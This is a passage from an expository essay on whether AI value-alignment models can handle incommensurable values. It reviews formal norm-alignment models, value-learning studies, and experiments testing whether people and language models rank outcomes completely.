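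Totals could also be expressed in a number system that extends beyond the real numbers and has many sizes of infinity. But if the resulting ranking is complete and impartial and respects the Pareto principle, Zame's result implies that nobody can describe it fully.

Someone who gives up completeness can compare two worlds with the same people by adding up each person's gain or loss in moving from one to the other. The rule ranks the worlds whenever at least one of the two totals, gains or losses, is finite. It is transitive and impartial, and it ranks the world with everyone at level 2 above the world with everyone at level 1. But it doesn't rank J against K, or the world where 999 people in every thousand are happy against the world where only one in every thousand is.

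## A formal model of value alignment built on both assumptions

Sierra and colleagues explicitly adopt both consequentialism and commensurability in their model, which measures how well a norm fits a value. A norm here is a rule that changes what actions lead to, such as a tax, and the value might be equality. They illustrate the model with a small game. Researchers who build software agents often test their ideas on worlds like this or a road network, which are much simpler than the infinite ones.

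### From preferences to alignment

The model has a set of states, a set of actions and a list of transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the state that results. For example, a worker with 1,000 euros who receives a salary of 2,000 moves to a state in which she has 3,000. A 20 per cent income tax replaces this transition with one that leaves her with 2,600.

The model represents values with preference scores. For any agent, value and two states *s* and *s′*, the score Prf(*s*, *s′*) is a number from −1 to 1. A positive score means the agent prefers *s′* to *s* with respect to that value, a negative score means she prefers *s*, and zero means she prefers neither. The further the score is from zero, the stronger the preference.

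To find out how well a norm fits a value, Sierra and colleagues look at the paths that are possible once the norm is in force. A path is a series of transitions, each starting where the last one ended. They score every step and take the average:

alignment = total of Prf(*s*, *s′*) over all steps of all paths ÷ total number of steps

Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling some at random and stopping each after a fixed number of steps. The norm is aligned with the value if the resulting average is positive and misaligned if it is negative. The average treats all transitions as equally likely, which they admit is unrealistic.

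An agent usually has several values, and a society has several agents, so the model needs a way to combine the scores. Sierra and colleagues give the example of an agent who scores a change differently for security and for privacy. They leave the method open but suggest the ordinary average, which gives the same answer whether we combine across values first or across agents first.

Other methods can give different answers. Suppose one citizen scores a new law at +0.8 for security and −0.4 for privacy, and another scores it at −0.4 and +0.8. If each citizen goes by the worse of her two scores, both are at −0.4 and the group is against the law. But if we first average the two citizens' scores on each value, we get +0.2 for each, so the worse score is also +0.2 and the group is in favour.

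### Two players and three taxes

Sierra and colleagues try out the model on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, here called Ada and Bruno, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 6 each, and if both defect, they get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. They play repeatedly, and a state of the world is how much each has accumulated.

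Under the first of the three norms, nobody pays tax. The second is an incremental tax, which takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The third is a flat tax of one third of every gain.

The value is equality. On the strictest of the paper's four readings of it, we measure inequality by dividing the gap between the players' totals by the larger total. The result is 0 if the players have the same amount and 1 if one of them has everything. The preference score for a round is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it. Suppose both players cooperate in the first round, and only Bruno defects in the second.

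| Norm | Totals after round 1 (Ada, Bruno) | Totals after round 2 | Inequality after round 2 | Score for round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6, 6 | 6, 15 | 9/15 = 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Incremental tax | 3, 3 | 3, 7 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Flat tax | 4, 4 | 4, 10 | 6/10 = 0.6 | −0.6 |

The incremental tax does slightly better because it takes a larger share of Bruno's 9 than of the 6 each player earned in the first round. The flat tax doesn't change the score because it shrinks the gap and the larger total by the same third, so their ratio stays the same. This is true in any game, however the two play. The table also shows why nobody should choose a tax by this score alone. The incremental tax leaves Ada with 3 instead of 6 and Bruno with 7 instead of 15, and the model doesn't include anything the tax might pay for.

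Each score is a difference between two levels of inequality, so when we add up the scores along a path, the intermediate levels cancel and only the inequality at the start and at the end remains. If Bruno had defected in the first round and both had cooperated in the second, the totals without tax would still have been 6 and 15, and the scores would still have added up to −0.6 (counting the players as equal before they start). The cancellation also means that no norm can score above zero when two players start out equal. The paper labels a norm that lets any inequality develop "misaligned" with equality, so only the differences between norms are very informative.

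*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the model and applies it to a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car in the safe state, so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. A norm of driving fast when safe scores about −0.22 because it can lead to an accident. The measure correctly ranks driving slowly higher, but a car that stays in the accident state also scores 0 at every step, since nothing changes there either. The measure records whether things get better or worse, but not how good they are, so we can only use it to compare norms that start from the same state.

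### What the simulation found

For the full test, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. In most set-ups one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. They used four formulas for what Ada might mean by equality:

| Ada's reading of equality | Which norm is best aligned |
|---|---|
| She wants a smaller gap relative to the larger total | The incremental tax, with the other two tied |
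| She wants more equality, but only if her own gain is no lower | All three tie, except that the incremental tax wins when Bruno always defects |
| She wants a larger gain for herself, but only if equality is no lower | The same as in the row above |
| She wants a larger gain for herself, whatever happens to equality | It depends on how the two play |

When both players chose at random, all three norms tied on every reading, because the players' totals tended to even out.

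The first row agrees with our two rounds, which are typical of a game where Ada always cooperates and Bruno cooperates half the time. The other rows are less reliable. The third formula gives half of Ada's proportional gain minus half of Bruno's. If both have 6 and Ada then gains 9 while Bruno gains nothing, the result is +0.3, but the description rules out a positive result when equality falls.

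The fourth formula, which divides Ada's gain in a round by her new total, has a different problem. If Ada always cooperates, under each norm she receives either nothing or one fixed amount in each round. Her first payment then scores 1, her second ½ and her third ⅓, whatever the amount is, so the three norms should tie. Sierra and colleagues report that no tax ranks first, the flat tax second and the incremental tax last. That order would make sense if the players started with some money, which would also avoid dividing by zero in the first round.

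The players' behaviour matters more than either of these details. Sierra and colleagues assume that norms work through incentives, but the simulated players choose at random, so they don't respond to them. Under all three norms, a player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defected every round, their totals would always be equal and every norm would score 0 on the first reading. The simulation shows how to calculate alignment, but it gives little reason to prefer one tax to another.

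### Where the two assumptions enter

The model assumes consequentialism through its preference score, Prf, which compares two states and doesn't depend on the action that leads from one to the other. Two actions that lead from *s* to the same *s′* therefore get the same score on every value. A norm, likewise, affects alignment only by changing which states people reach. A modeller can still count a broken promise by including it in the description of the state, which in effect means ranking histories.

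The model assumes commensurability at two points. The first is within a single value, because Prf assigns a number to every pair of states. An agent who thinks that neither state is better, and that they aren't equally good, has no number to enter, since zero already means "equally preferred".

The second point is where we combine values. Suppose the official scores a change in the law at +0.8 for security and −0.8 for privacy. The average is 0, so the old and new laws tie. If a small amendment raises the privacy score to −0.78, the average becomes +0.01 and the new law ranks higher. The official might think, as in the small-improvement argument, that the amendment improves the new law without making it better than the old one, but she can't express that view in this model. Another way of combining the scores might give a different number, but it would still rank one law above the other or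 make them tie.

The average also assumes that a tenth of a point means as much for privacy as for security. Both scales run from −1 to 1, but that doesn't give them a common unit, because someone had to decide how bad a loss of privacy must be to count as −1. If the official had reserved −1 for a much worse loss, the same change might have scored −0.4, and the new law would have won easily. As we saw with Arrow's theorem, adding scores makes sense only if their units are comparable.

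The definition doesn't require transitivity, so an agent can score the move from A to B at +0.5, from B to C at +0.5, and from C back to A at +0.5. A norm that kept society moving through this cycle forever would have an alignment of 0.5, even though society would return to where it started every three steps.

The strict equality formula can't produce such a circle, because its scores always add up to zero when we return to the same state. But the formula for personal gain can reward going in circles even when the preferences behind it are transitive. Suppose someone's wealth goes from 1 to 2, then to 4, and then back to 1. The scores are +0.5, +0.5 and −0.75, which add up to +0.25. By this measure, a norm that repeated this cycle forever would be aligned with her wish to get richer, even though each cycle would leave her no richer than before. A modeller can prevent this by giving each state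 a number and using the difference between two states' numbers as the score, but that builds a complete ranking of states into the model from the start.

### Choosing an action

Sierra and colleagues score norms, but they also intend values to help decide which of two actions is better. The simplest method would be to average the scores of the state that each available action leads to and choose the action with the highest average. Suppose the official's country is currently in state R, with the warrant law and the bad database. She divides each change on her ten-point scales by ten to get a score.

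| Action | Security | Privacy | Average | Does the result score at least 3 on both values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Fix the database (Q) | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | Yes |
| Allow free searches (P) | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | No |
| Allow free searches but delete old records (P+) | +0.6 | −0.35 | +0.125 | No |

By the averages, P and Q tie and P+ wins. The last column uses a different method, from *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024). In this method, an agent also judges actions by their results, but doesn't add or average anything. The agent has a minimum standard for each value, and a fact is acceptable if it meets them all. The agent may only take actions that bring about acceptable facts. If the official demands at least 3 for security and at least 3 for privacy, and we treat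 each law's result as a single fact, she can only fix the database.

Wyner and colleagues build this into STRIPS, a planning system from 1971 in which each action has conditions that must hold before it, facts that it makes true and facts that it makes false. In their example, an agent requires a weight of at least 1 on one value and at least 2 on another. The first of the four facts has weights of 2 and 1, so it is unacceptable on the second value, while the other three are acceptable. At the start, the first two facts are true, and the agent wants to make the fourth one true. One plan removes the unacceptable fact on the way, and another leaves it alone. Both are allowed, because neither makes the unacceptable fact true. If we add an action that achieves the goal but also makes that fact true, the agent can't use it. Wyner and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which an action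 that starts from an unacceptable fact has to remove it.

This is a satisficing theory and a small counterexample to Sierra and colleagues' remark that consequentialism eventually commits us to commensurable values. The agent checks each value separately, so it doesn't need to know how much of one is worth how much of another.

But this has drawbacks. If the official lowers both standards to 2, all four laws pass, including R, which is worse than Q on both values. If she raises them to 5, none pass. When several actions pass, the formalism provides no way to choose between them, which Wyner and colleagues leave for later work. They also allow a special weight, written "?", for a value that has no bearing on a fact. A fact with this weight passes the test for that value, so the weight doesn't record incommensurability.

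An agent could use both methods, first removing the actions that fail a minimum standard and then averaging the scores of the rest. It would need commensurable values only for the second stage.

### Writing values down

Both methods start from numbers that someone must supply. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d’Inverno, 2024) proposes a way to turn a word like "fairness" into something a computer can check. It arranges a value as a branching diagram, with the general idea at the top, more specific versions below, and testable properties at the bottom.

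Their example is uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. A community that supported older people found this unsuitable, because the older people mostly needed help and couldn't volunteer much. This community understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

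Each property also has an importance. Alignment is the average, across all properties, of a property's importance times the degree to which it is satisfied. In one case, balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and is satisfied to degree 0.5, while an even division of work has an importance of 0.5 and is satisfied to degree 0.9. The alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475.

Osman and d'Inverno recognise that people may find it easier to give a partial order of importance than exact numbers. They suggest converting such an order into numbers, because numbers are easier to calculate with. But if a community has left two properties unranked, any conversion will either rank them or make them equal, so the computer will use a judgement that nobody in the community made.

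It's also easy to make mistakes when writing values down by hand. The published formula for balanced give and take divides a person's requests for help by her offers of help, and counts the property as satisfied when the result is greater than 1. This is surely a slip, but an app that used the formula as written would reward people who ask for more help than they offer.

### Learning the weights from choices

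Because of errors like this, some researchers would rather infer values from what people choose. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that human preferences may be incomplete because of incommensurable values. Its definitions nevertheless assume that each person has a weak order (a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties) for every value and another overall. They also assume that the overall ranking comes from adding up the scores on the separate values with fixed weights.

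They tested the method on 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and how often the trains ran. The researchers assumed that the choices reflected three values, which were saving time, saving money and comfort. A neural network learned to score routes on each value. The program then sorted the travellers into groups and searched for the weights on the values that best matched each group's choices, repeating the two steps a preset number of times.

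| Model | Share of choices it matched, averaged over travellers |
|---|---|
| One set of weights for everybody | 80.7% |
| Three groups, each with its own weights | 84.5% |
| A single model that ignores the three values | 96.4% |

When the program sorted travellers into three groups, about 262 cared almost only about comfort, 88 mainly about time, and 38 mainly about cost. There is some evidence that these groups are real. The time-minded group contained more than twice the average share of business travellers, and the cost-minded group nearly twice the average share of shoppers, even though the program had no information about why people were travelling.

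The figure for comfort is harder to trust. When one route had both fewer changes and more frequent trains, the researchers counted it as more comfortable. In 28 per cent of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. The researchers didn't specify which of these was more comfortable, so the network could rank them either way. With only one set of weights, nearly all the weight went to comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the network ranked these routes in whatever way best predicted people's choices. Part of the model's comfort score may therefore have little to do with comfort.

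The network can also vary the scores on each value without changing the order they give. Suppose a traveller prefers route A to B and B to C, and the routes rank A, C, B on comfort and B, C, A on speed. If the scores for comfort and speed are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.3, 0.3) for C, then weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the traveller's overall order. If C's scores are (0.3, 0.7) instead, the order on each value is the same, but no weights produce the traveller's order. Putting A above B requires comfort to weigh more than speed, and putting B above C requires the opposite. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a case like this to explain why their program learns the scores and the weights together. Because the program searches for scores that make fixed weights work, its success can't show that people's values already had such weights.

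The model that matched 96.4 per cent leads the researchers to conclude that people's utilities are more complicated than a weighted sum of a few simple values. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the travellers' rankings were incomplete. The better model also gives every route a single number, so it ranks all of them. And the travellers had to pick one of two routes each time, so someone who couldn't rank the two would have left the same record as someone with a clear preference.

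Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues move from single choices to whole courses of action in a later paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They describe their model as fundamentally consequentialist or utilitarian. It ranks trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The model gives each step a reward for each value, adds up each value's rewards along the trajectory, and combines the totals using fixed weights.

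The paper illustrates the weights with a driver who treats efficiency as twice as important as sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because traffic jams waste fuel. A motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway. So the driver takes the motorway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency, which matters more to her.

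Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. If we measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would be −1.0 and −0.6, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver should go through the city, even though the routes are the same. Calling one value "twice as important" as another therefore has no definite meaning until we specify the units for each.

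Learning from behaviour also leaves some comparisons open. If someone always chooses *a* when *b* and *c* are available, we learn nothing about how she ranks *b* against *c*, but any reward function we infer from her choices will rank them. The 2026 paper deals with this by asking people to compare pairs of trajectories and say how much better one is than the other with respect to each value. This helps when people have an answer, but those who don't may make one up.

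### Procedures and plural values

The philosopher John Tasioulas objects to the idea that ethical AI means satisfying preferences as fully as possible. He thinks that the procedures people use to reach decisions can matter apart from the results, and that no single measure captures the plurality of values.

The first complaint clearly applies to the taxed game. Suppose Ada and Bruno vote for the incremental tax in one society, and a dictator imposes it on them in another. The payoffs are the same, so the states are the same, and the tax is exactly as well aligned with equality in both.

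Osman and d'Inverno anticipate the worry that their properties concern only outcomes, and reply that a property can also attach to an action, for example that lying is never acceptable. "The players agreed to this tax" could likewise be a property in the model. The 2026 model goes further, because its rewards depend on the action as well as the state. One of its test cases is a firefighter who values both professionalism and saving as many lives as possible. Rushing into a fierce fire to evacuate people scores well on saving lives but can score badly on professionalism because of how the firefighter goes about it.

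This answers the objection that the models have no room for procedures. But once a procedure is in the model, it becomes one more number in an average. Suppose the dictator's tax scores −1 for consent and +0.5 on each of three other values. The average is +0.125, so the model favours imposing the tax. Someone who thinks that consent matters but can be outweighed may accept this result, while someone who thinks that people have a right to be consulted will not. A minimum standard of the kind that Wyner and colleagues use would suit the second view better.

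The model does not reduce all values to one. Sierra and colleagues define alignment for one value at a time, and averaging across values is optional. A minister could skip the averaging and read the results separately, learning for example that a tax does well on equality and badly on prosperity. She would still need to rank every pair of states by each value, and the example of comfort on the Swiss trains suggests that this is not always possible, even for a single value.

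## Do people and language models rank outcomes completely?

The Swiss rail travellers had to pick one of two routes, and most studies that infer values from choices work the same way. Suppose that someone books a holiday in Lisbon when she could have gone to Barcelona. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives three possible explanations:

- She prefers Lisbon.
- She finds the two cities incommensurable and picks Lisbon arbitrarily.
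- She finds the choice hard at first, but thinks it over until she prefers Lisbon.

We can't tell from the booking alone which of these is true, or whether she was indifferent and tossed a coin. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that we can infer preferences directly from choices if we assume that preferences are complete. But then we can't use those choices to test the assumption.

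Asking people the same question again shows only a little about whether their rankings are complete. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) mention many experiments in which people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice repeatedly. Researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences, but a person may also switch because she is indifferent, has changed her mind or isn't paying attention. To find a gap in someone's ranking, an experimenter has to offer more than two answers or look at a pattern of choices.

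### Paying to wait and letting chance decide

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost. A person who is indifferent between the lotteries loses nothing by choosing at once, so she has no reason to pay for a delay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded from their results that preferences are "significantly incomplete." However, a person with complete preferences might also pay to wait if she expects her tastes to change. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, planned a related experiment in which people go through lists of choices and may defer some of them. The range of choices that a person defers measures the size of the gap in her preferences.

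Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, avoided the problem of changing tastes by letting people have a choice made at random. Each person first picked red or black as a winning colour, and then made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls. Urn A started with 100 red balls, and five turned black with each new choice until all 100 were black. Urn B always held the same mixture, which nobody in the room knew. Drawing a ball of the winning colour paid €15. People could instead tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then choose for them.

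Someone who thinks Urn B has about 42 winning balls should choose Urn A when it has 45 or more and Urn B when Urn A has 40 or fewer. If her estimate is exactly 40, she is indifferent only when Urn A also has 40, so anyone with a single estimate should tick the middle box at most once. But if she can only say that Urn B has between 33 and 47 winning balls, she may be unable to rank the urns when Urn A has 35, 40 or 45, and may tick the middle box all three times. This is the small-improvement test with balls in place of dollars, since five extra winning balls improve Urn A without making it better than Urn B.

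Cettolin and Riedl ran three versions:

| Urn A against | People analysed | Share who left the choice to chance at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| Urn B, same €15 prize | 35 | 48% |
| A certain €7.50 | 40 | 10% |
| Urn B, with its prize raised to €20 | 38 | About 60% |

The second version checks whether people carelessly tick the middle box whenever two options seem close. People who do this should also tick it for the certain payment, and few did. In the third version, people left the choice to chance more often when Urn A had 55 or 60 winning balls. This fits the theory, because a bigger prize makes Urn B comparable with better versions of Urn A.

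Another possible explanation is that people hardly notice the difference between a 35 and a 40 per cent chance. Cettolin and Riedl used a separate set of lotteries to estimate how sensitive each person was to such differences. Of the 17 people in the first version who ticked the box repeatedly, only three were insensitive enough for this to explain their choices. The published article, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), finds that about half the subjects fit a model of incomplete preferences.

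The samples are small, partly because Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who turned down a guaranteed prize or chose a guaranteed loss (20 of the 55 in the first version). They report similar results with everyone included. Some people may simply enjoy leaving things to chance, though that taste would have to disappear when the alternative is a guaranteed payment.

These experiments are good evidence that many people have incomplete preferences, but they don't show that values are incommensurable. Money was the only value at stake, and people couldn't rank the urns because they didn't know what was in Urn B. Anyone who counted the balls would have known which urn gave the better chance of winning.

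### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react when someone weighs money against a value such as friendship or human life. In an experiment they published in 2000, people read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for other hospital needs. Some read that he decided quickly, and others that he thought about it for a long time. People judged him more harshly if he had thought for a long time, even when he then saved the boy. When he instead had to choose between two sick boys, people thought better of him if he took his time.

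Tetlock calls the choice between the boy and the money a taboo trade-off, and the choice between the two boys a tragic one. The results for taboo trade-offs fit a ranking of life above money better than they fit incommensurability. People who want the director to save the boy immediately seem to have already ranked his life above the money. They may give life lexical priority over money, which is compatible with a complete ranking. They may also think, as Raz did about companionship, that a decent person doesn't consider the exchange. In the tragic case, people approve of hesitation, but this may be because the options tie, as in *Sophie's Choice*.

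The study is better evidence of what people think of those who make such comparisons than of whether the comparisons have answers. A hospital with a fixed budget can't pay for every treatment, so it has to decide how much to spend on saving a life, however offensive people find the question. The study does show that a survey asking people to put a price on life may measure their disapproval of the question instead of how they rank the outcomes.

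### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers have put similar questions to language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. They can ask a model thousands of questions without fatigue affecting its answers. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times in both orders, to allow for any tendency to choose the option listed first.

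They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because a model sometimes changes its answer, their method gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The curve has a mean, *μ*, and a spread, *σ*. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and each *σ*² is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best match the recorded answers, and the researchers test the result on answers that it hasn't used.

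Mazeika and colleagues found that both the fit and transitivity improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if every choice were made by coin toss. Larger models also chose the same outcome more consistently when a question was repeated or its options were reordered. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete.

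The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities correctly predict 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. The paper also reports a mismatch between these utilities and how the models behave. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely in the earlier study, for example by naming a painting to save from a fire, even the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility only a little more than 60 per cent of the time.

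### How forced choices hide a gap

Decisiveness is a poor test of completeness. Suppose an official can't rank law P against law Q but has to choose between them every week. If her rule is to settle hard cases in favour of security, she will choose P each time. Her choices will be decisive and free of cycles, and a utility function will fit them exactly, even though she has no view about which law is better.

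She might instead pick at random, choosing P one week and Q the next. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a machine that learns a person's preferences from her choices. They prove that if she must choose between options she can't compare, she will look boundedly rational to the machine, like someone who has a ranking but can't follow it reliably. This happens because she may reverse her choice when she sees the same options again.

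Her choices also break negative transitivity, a rule that every complete and transitive ranking obeys. Under this rule, if she doesn't prefer X to Y and doesn't prefer Y to Z, then she doesn't prefer X to Z. The official doesn't prefer P+ to Q, and doesn't prefer Q to P, but she does prefer P+ to P. The mistake could matter in practice because, in Benavoli and colleagues' model, the machine always leaves a fully rational person in charge. If she seems boundedly rational, it leaves her in charge only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what she wants.

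The bell-curve method can mistake a gap for noise in the same way. Suppose the official always chooses P+ over P, but tosses a coin when either is up against Q. These numbers fit her choices almost perfectly:

| Option | Mean utility | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.1 |
| P+ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.25 | 5 |

They imply that she chooses P+ over P more than 99.9 per cent of the time, P+ over Q 52 per cent of the time and P over Q 48 per cent of the time. A researcher would conclude that she has a complete ranking, with Q between P and P+, and that her feelings about Q vary widely. The large spread no longer fits her choices if we add Q+, a small improvement on Q that she always chooses over Q but can't rank against P or P+. A gap in her ranking could then show up as a poor fit, but only if the researcher includes enough sets of options like this one.

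Mazeika and colleagues came close to such a test. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They infer that a model answers "A" every time to express indifference. They also show that counting these answers as 50–50 makes the utility function fit better.

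But we would expect the same answers if the options were incommensurable. Perhaps the model can't rank the car against any sum between $2,000 and $8,000. One could test this by offering $3,100. If the model were indifferent at $3,000, the extra $100 should make it choose the money. If it still answered "A" at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, while always choosing the larger of two sums of money, that would suggest a gap in its ranking.

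Wang concludes more strongly that choice behaviour alone can never clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This is true of a single choice, but a pattern of choices can be evidence of incommensurability, as in Cettolin and Riedl's urn experiment, if we also make some assumptions about how an indifferent or confused person would choose.

### Improving one option step by step

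Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested language models with improvements of this kind on a large scale. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each. People revised some of these sets and another model, GPT-5.5, checked them all, which left 100. Each model in the study then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model ranks outcomes consistently, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same outcome. The table gives the share of cases in which the win rate never fell as the versions improved. "Reasoning" means that the model works through the question before it answers.

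| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (the smallest GPT-5.4) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (the largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The average across all 16 set-ups that Ajayi and colleagues tested was 59.5 per cent. Reasoning helped every size of GPT-5.4 but made GLM-4.5 worse. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 did better than the largest, which counts against the idea that bigger models always have more coherent preferences. Ajayi and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate large ones.

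The test is strict, since one small dip among seven win rates counts as a failure. Most of the curves rose overall, and a curve that never falls fits them closely. The ladders did not cause the failures, since the models chose the better version about 97 per cent of the time when Ajayi and colleagues asked them to compare two from the same ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it had written the ladders itself, so its lead over the other models may not mean much.

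Ajayi and colleagues describe the failures as incoherence. In a typical case, a model chooses the improved version of outcome X over the original, the original over outcome Y, and Y over the improved version, which forms a cycle. But an official who couldn't rank P or P+ against Q might make the same choices, taking Q over P+ on Monday and P over Q on Tuesday because she had to choose something. Those two choices would be arbitrary, so she would seem to have circular preferences when she didn't.

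The models usually gave the same answer nearly every time, but this doesn't rule out arbitrary choices. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so even an arbitrary answer would tend to recur.

The failures also cluster by subject. With reasoning on, the models passed 89 per cent of the tests about life and species, but 43 per cent of those about religion and 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the disagreements in the texts they learned from. We would expect a similar pattern if the models had gaps in their rankings where values are hardest to weigh against each other. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right, because the models always had to choose.

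### Letting models decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing between two options. The models first compared 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy. They gave one of the two neutral answers in 48.2 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. When the models had to pick one of the two values, the results no longer showed this neutrality.

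We can't count all these answers as gaps, because a gap means that someone has considered everything and still cannot rank the options. "Equal Preference" means that the values tie, which is a ranking. "Depends" is a sensible answer to a question about truthfulness and privacy in general, even from someone who could rank any two particular laws.

Concrete choices are a better test, and Mahajan and colleagues also gave the models dilemmas with two possible actions. Llama models mostly chose one of the actions, but some small Mistral models gave a neutral answer nearly every time. These neutral answers are consistent with incomplete preferences, but also with a habit of avoiding controversial questions. Adding "I cannot compare them" as an answer would help only if the respondent could tell incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty. Wang doubts that most people can do this reliably,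 and there is little reason to expect models trained on human writing to do better.

Mahajan and colleagues also checked whether the values a model ranks highly in the abstract are the ones it favours in dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and then excluded them. The ranking based on the model's definite answers therefore matched its choices in dilemmas better than the full ranking it gave when it had to choose. But when the researchers also allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained to produce a stable ranking.

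### Changing the task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and put the questions after long stretches of computer code. The measured utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. However, none of these changes gave the models a different reason for choosing.

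In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) told five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script, and compared the results with those for a plain question. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the answers from each pair of tasks, and found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of 300 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answers most, in 33 of its 60 cases, and the smallest model changed its answers least.

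In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The broad order of the kinds of outcome stayed the same across tasks, but the order within each kind often changed. The rates at which models traded one good for another also changed, typically by a factor of about 2.5. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A change of that size would make the rate four or 25 instead of ten, so quoting such a rate without naming the task makes little sense.

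These may not be changes in the model's own preferences, since a model that writes a video diary for somebody may be predicting what that person would say. But if we treat the answers as the model's own, each task gives a separate utility function for the same model. We can then treat these functions like the official's range of acceptable weights, and count one outcome as better than another only if it has the higher utility in every task. Under this rule, the model ranks the broad kinds of outcome but leaves many outcomes of the same kind unranked, even though it picked one every time Trhlik and colleagues asked it to choose.

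## Designing AI agents for values without a common measure

AI agents already choose between options that people find hard to rank. Wang argues that current agents cannot tell when two options are incommensurable (the Identification Problem). Wang also argues that they cannot settle such a choice as people sometimes do, by thinking about what matters until they come to prefer one option (the Resolution Problem).

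### How one score hides a hard choice

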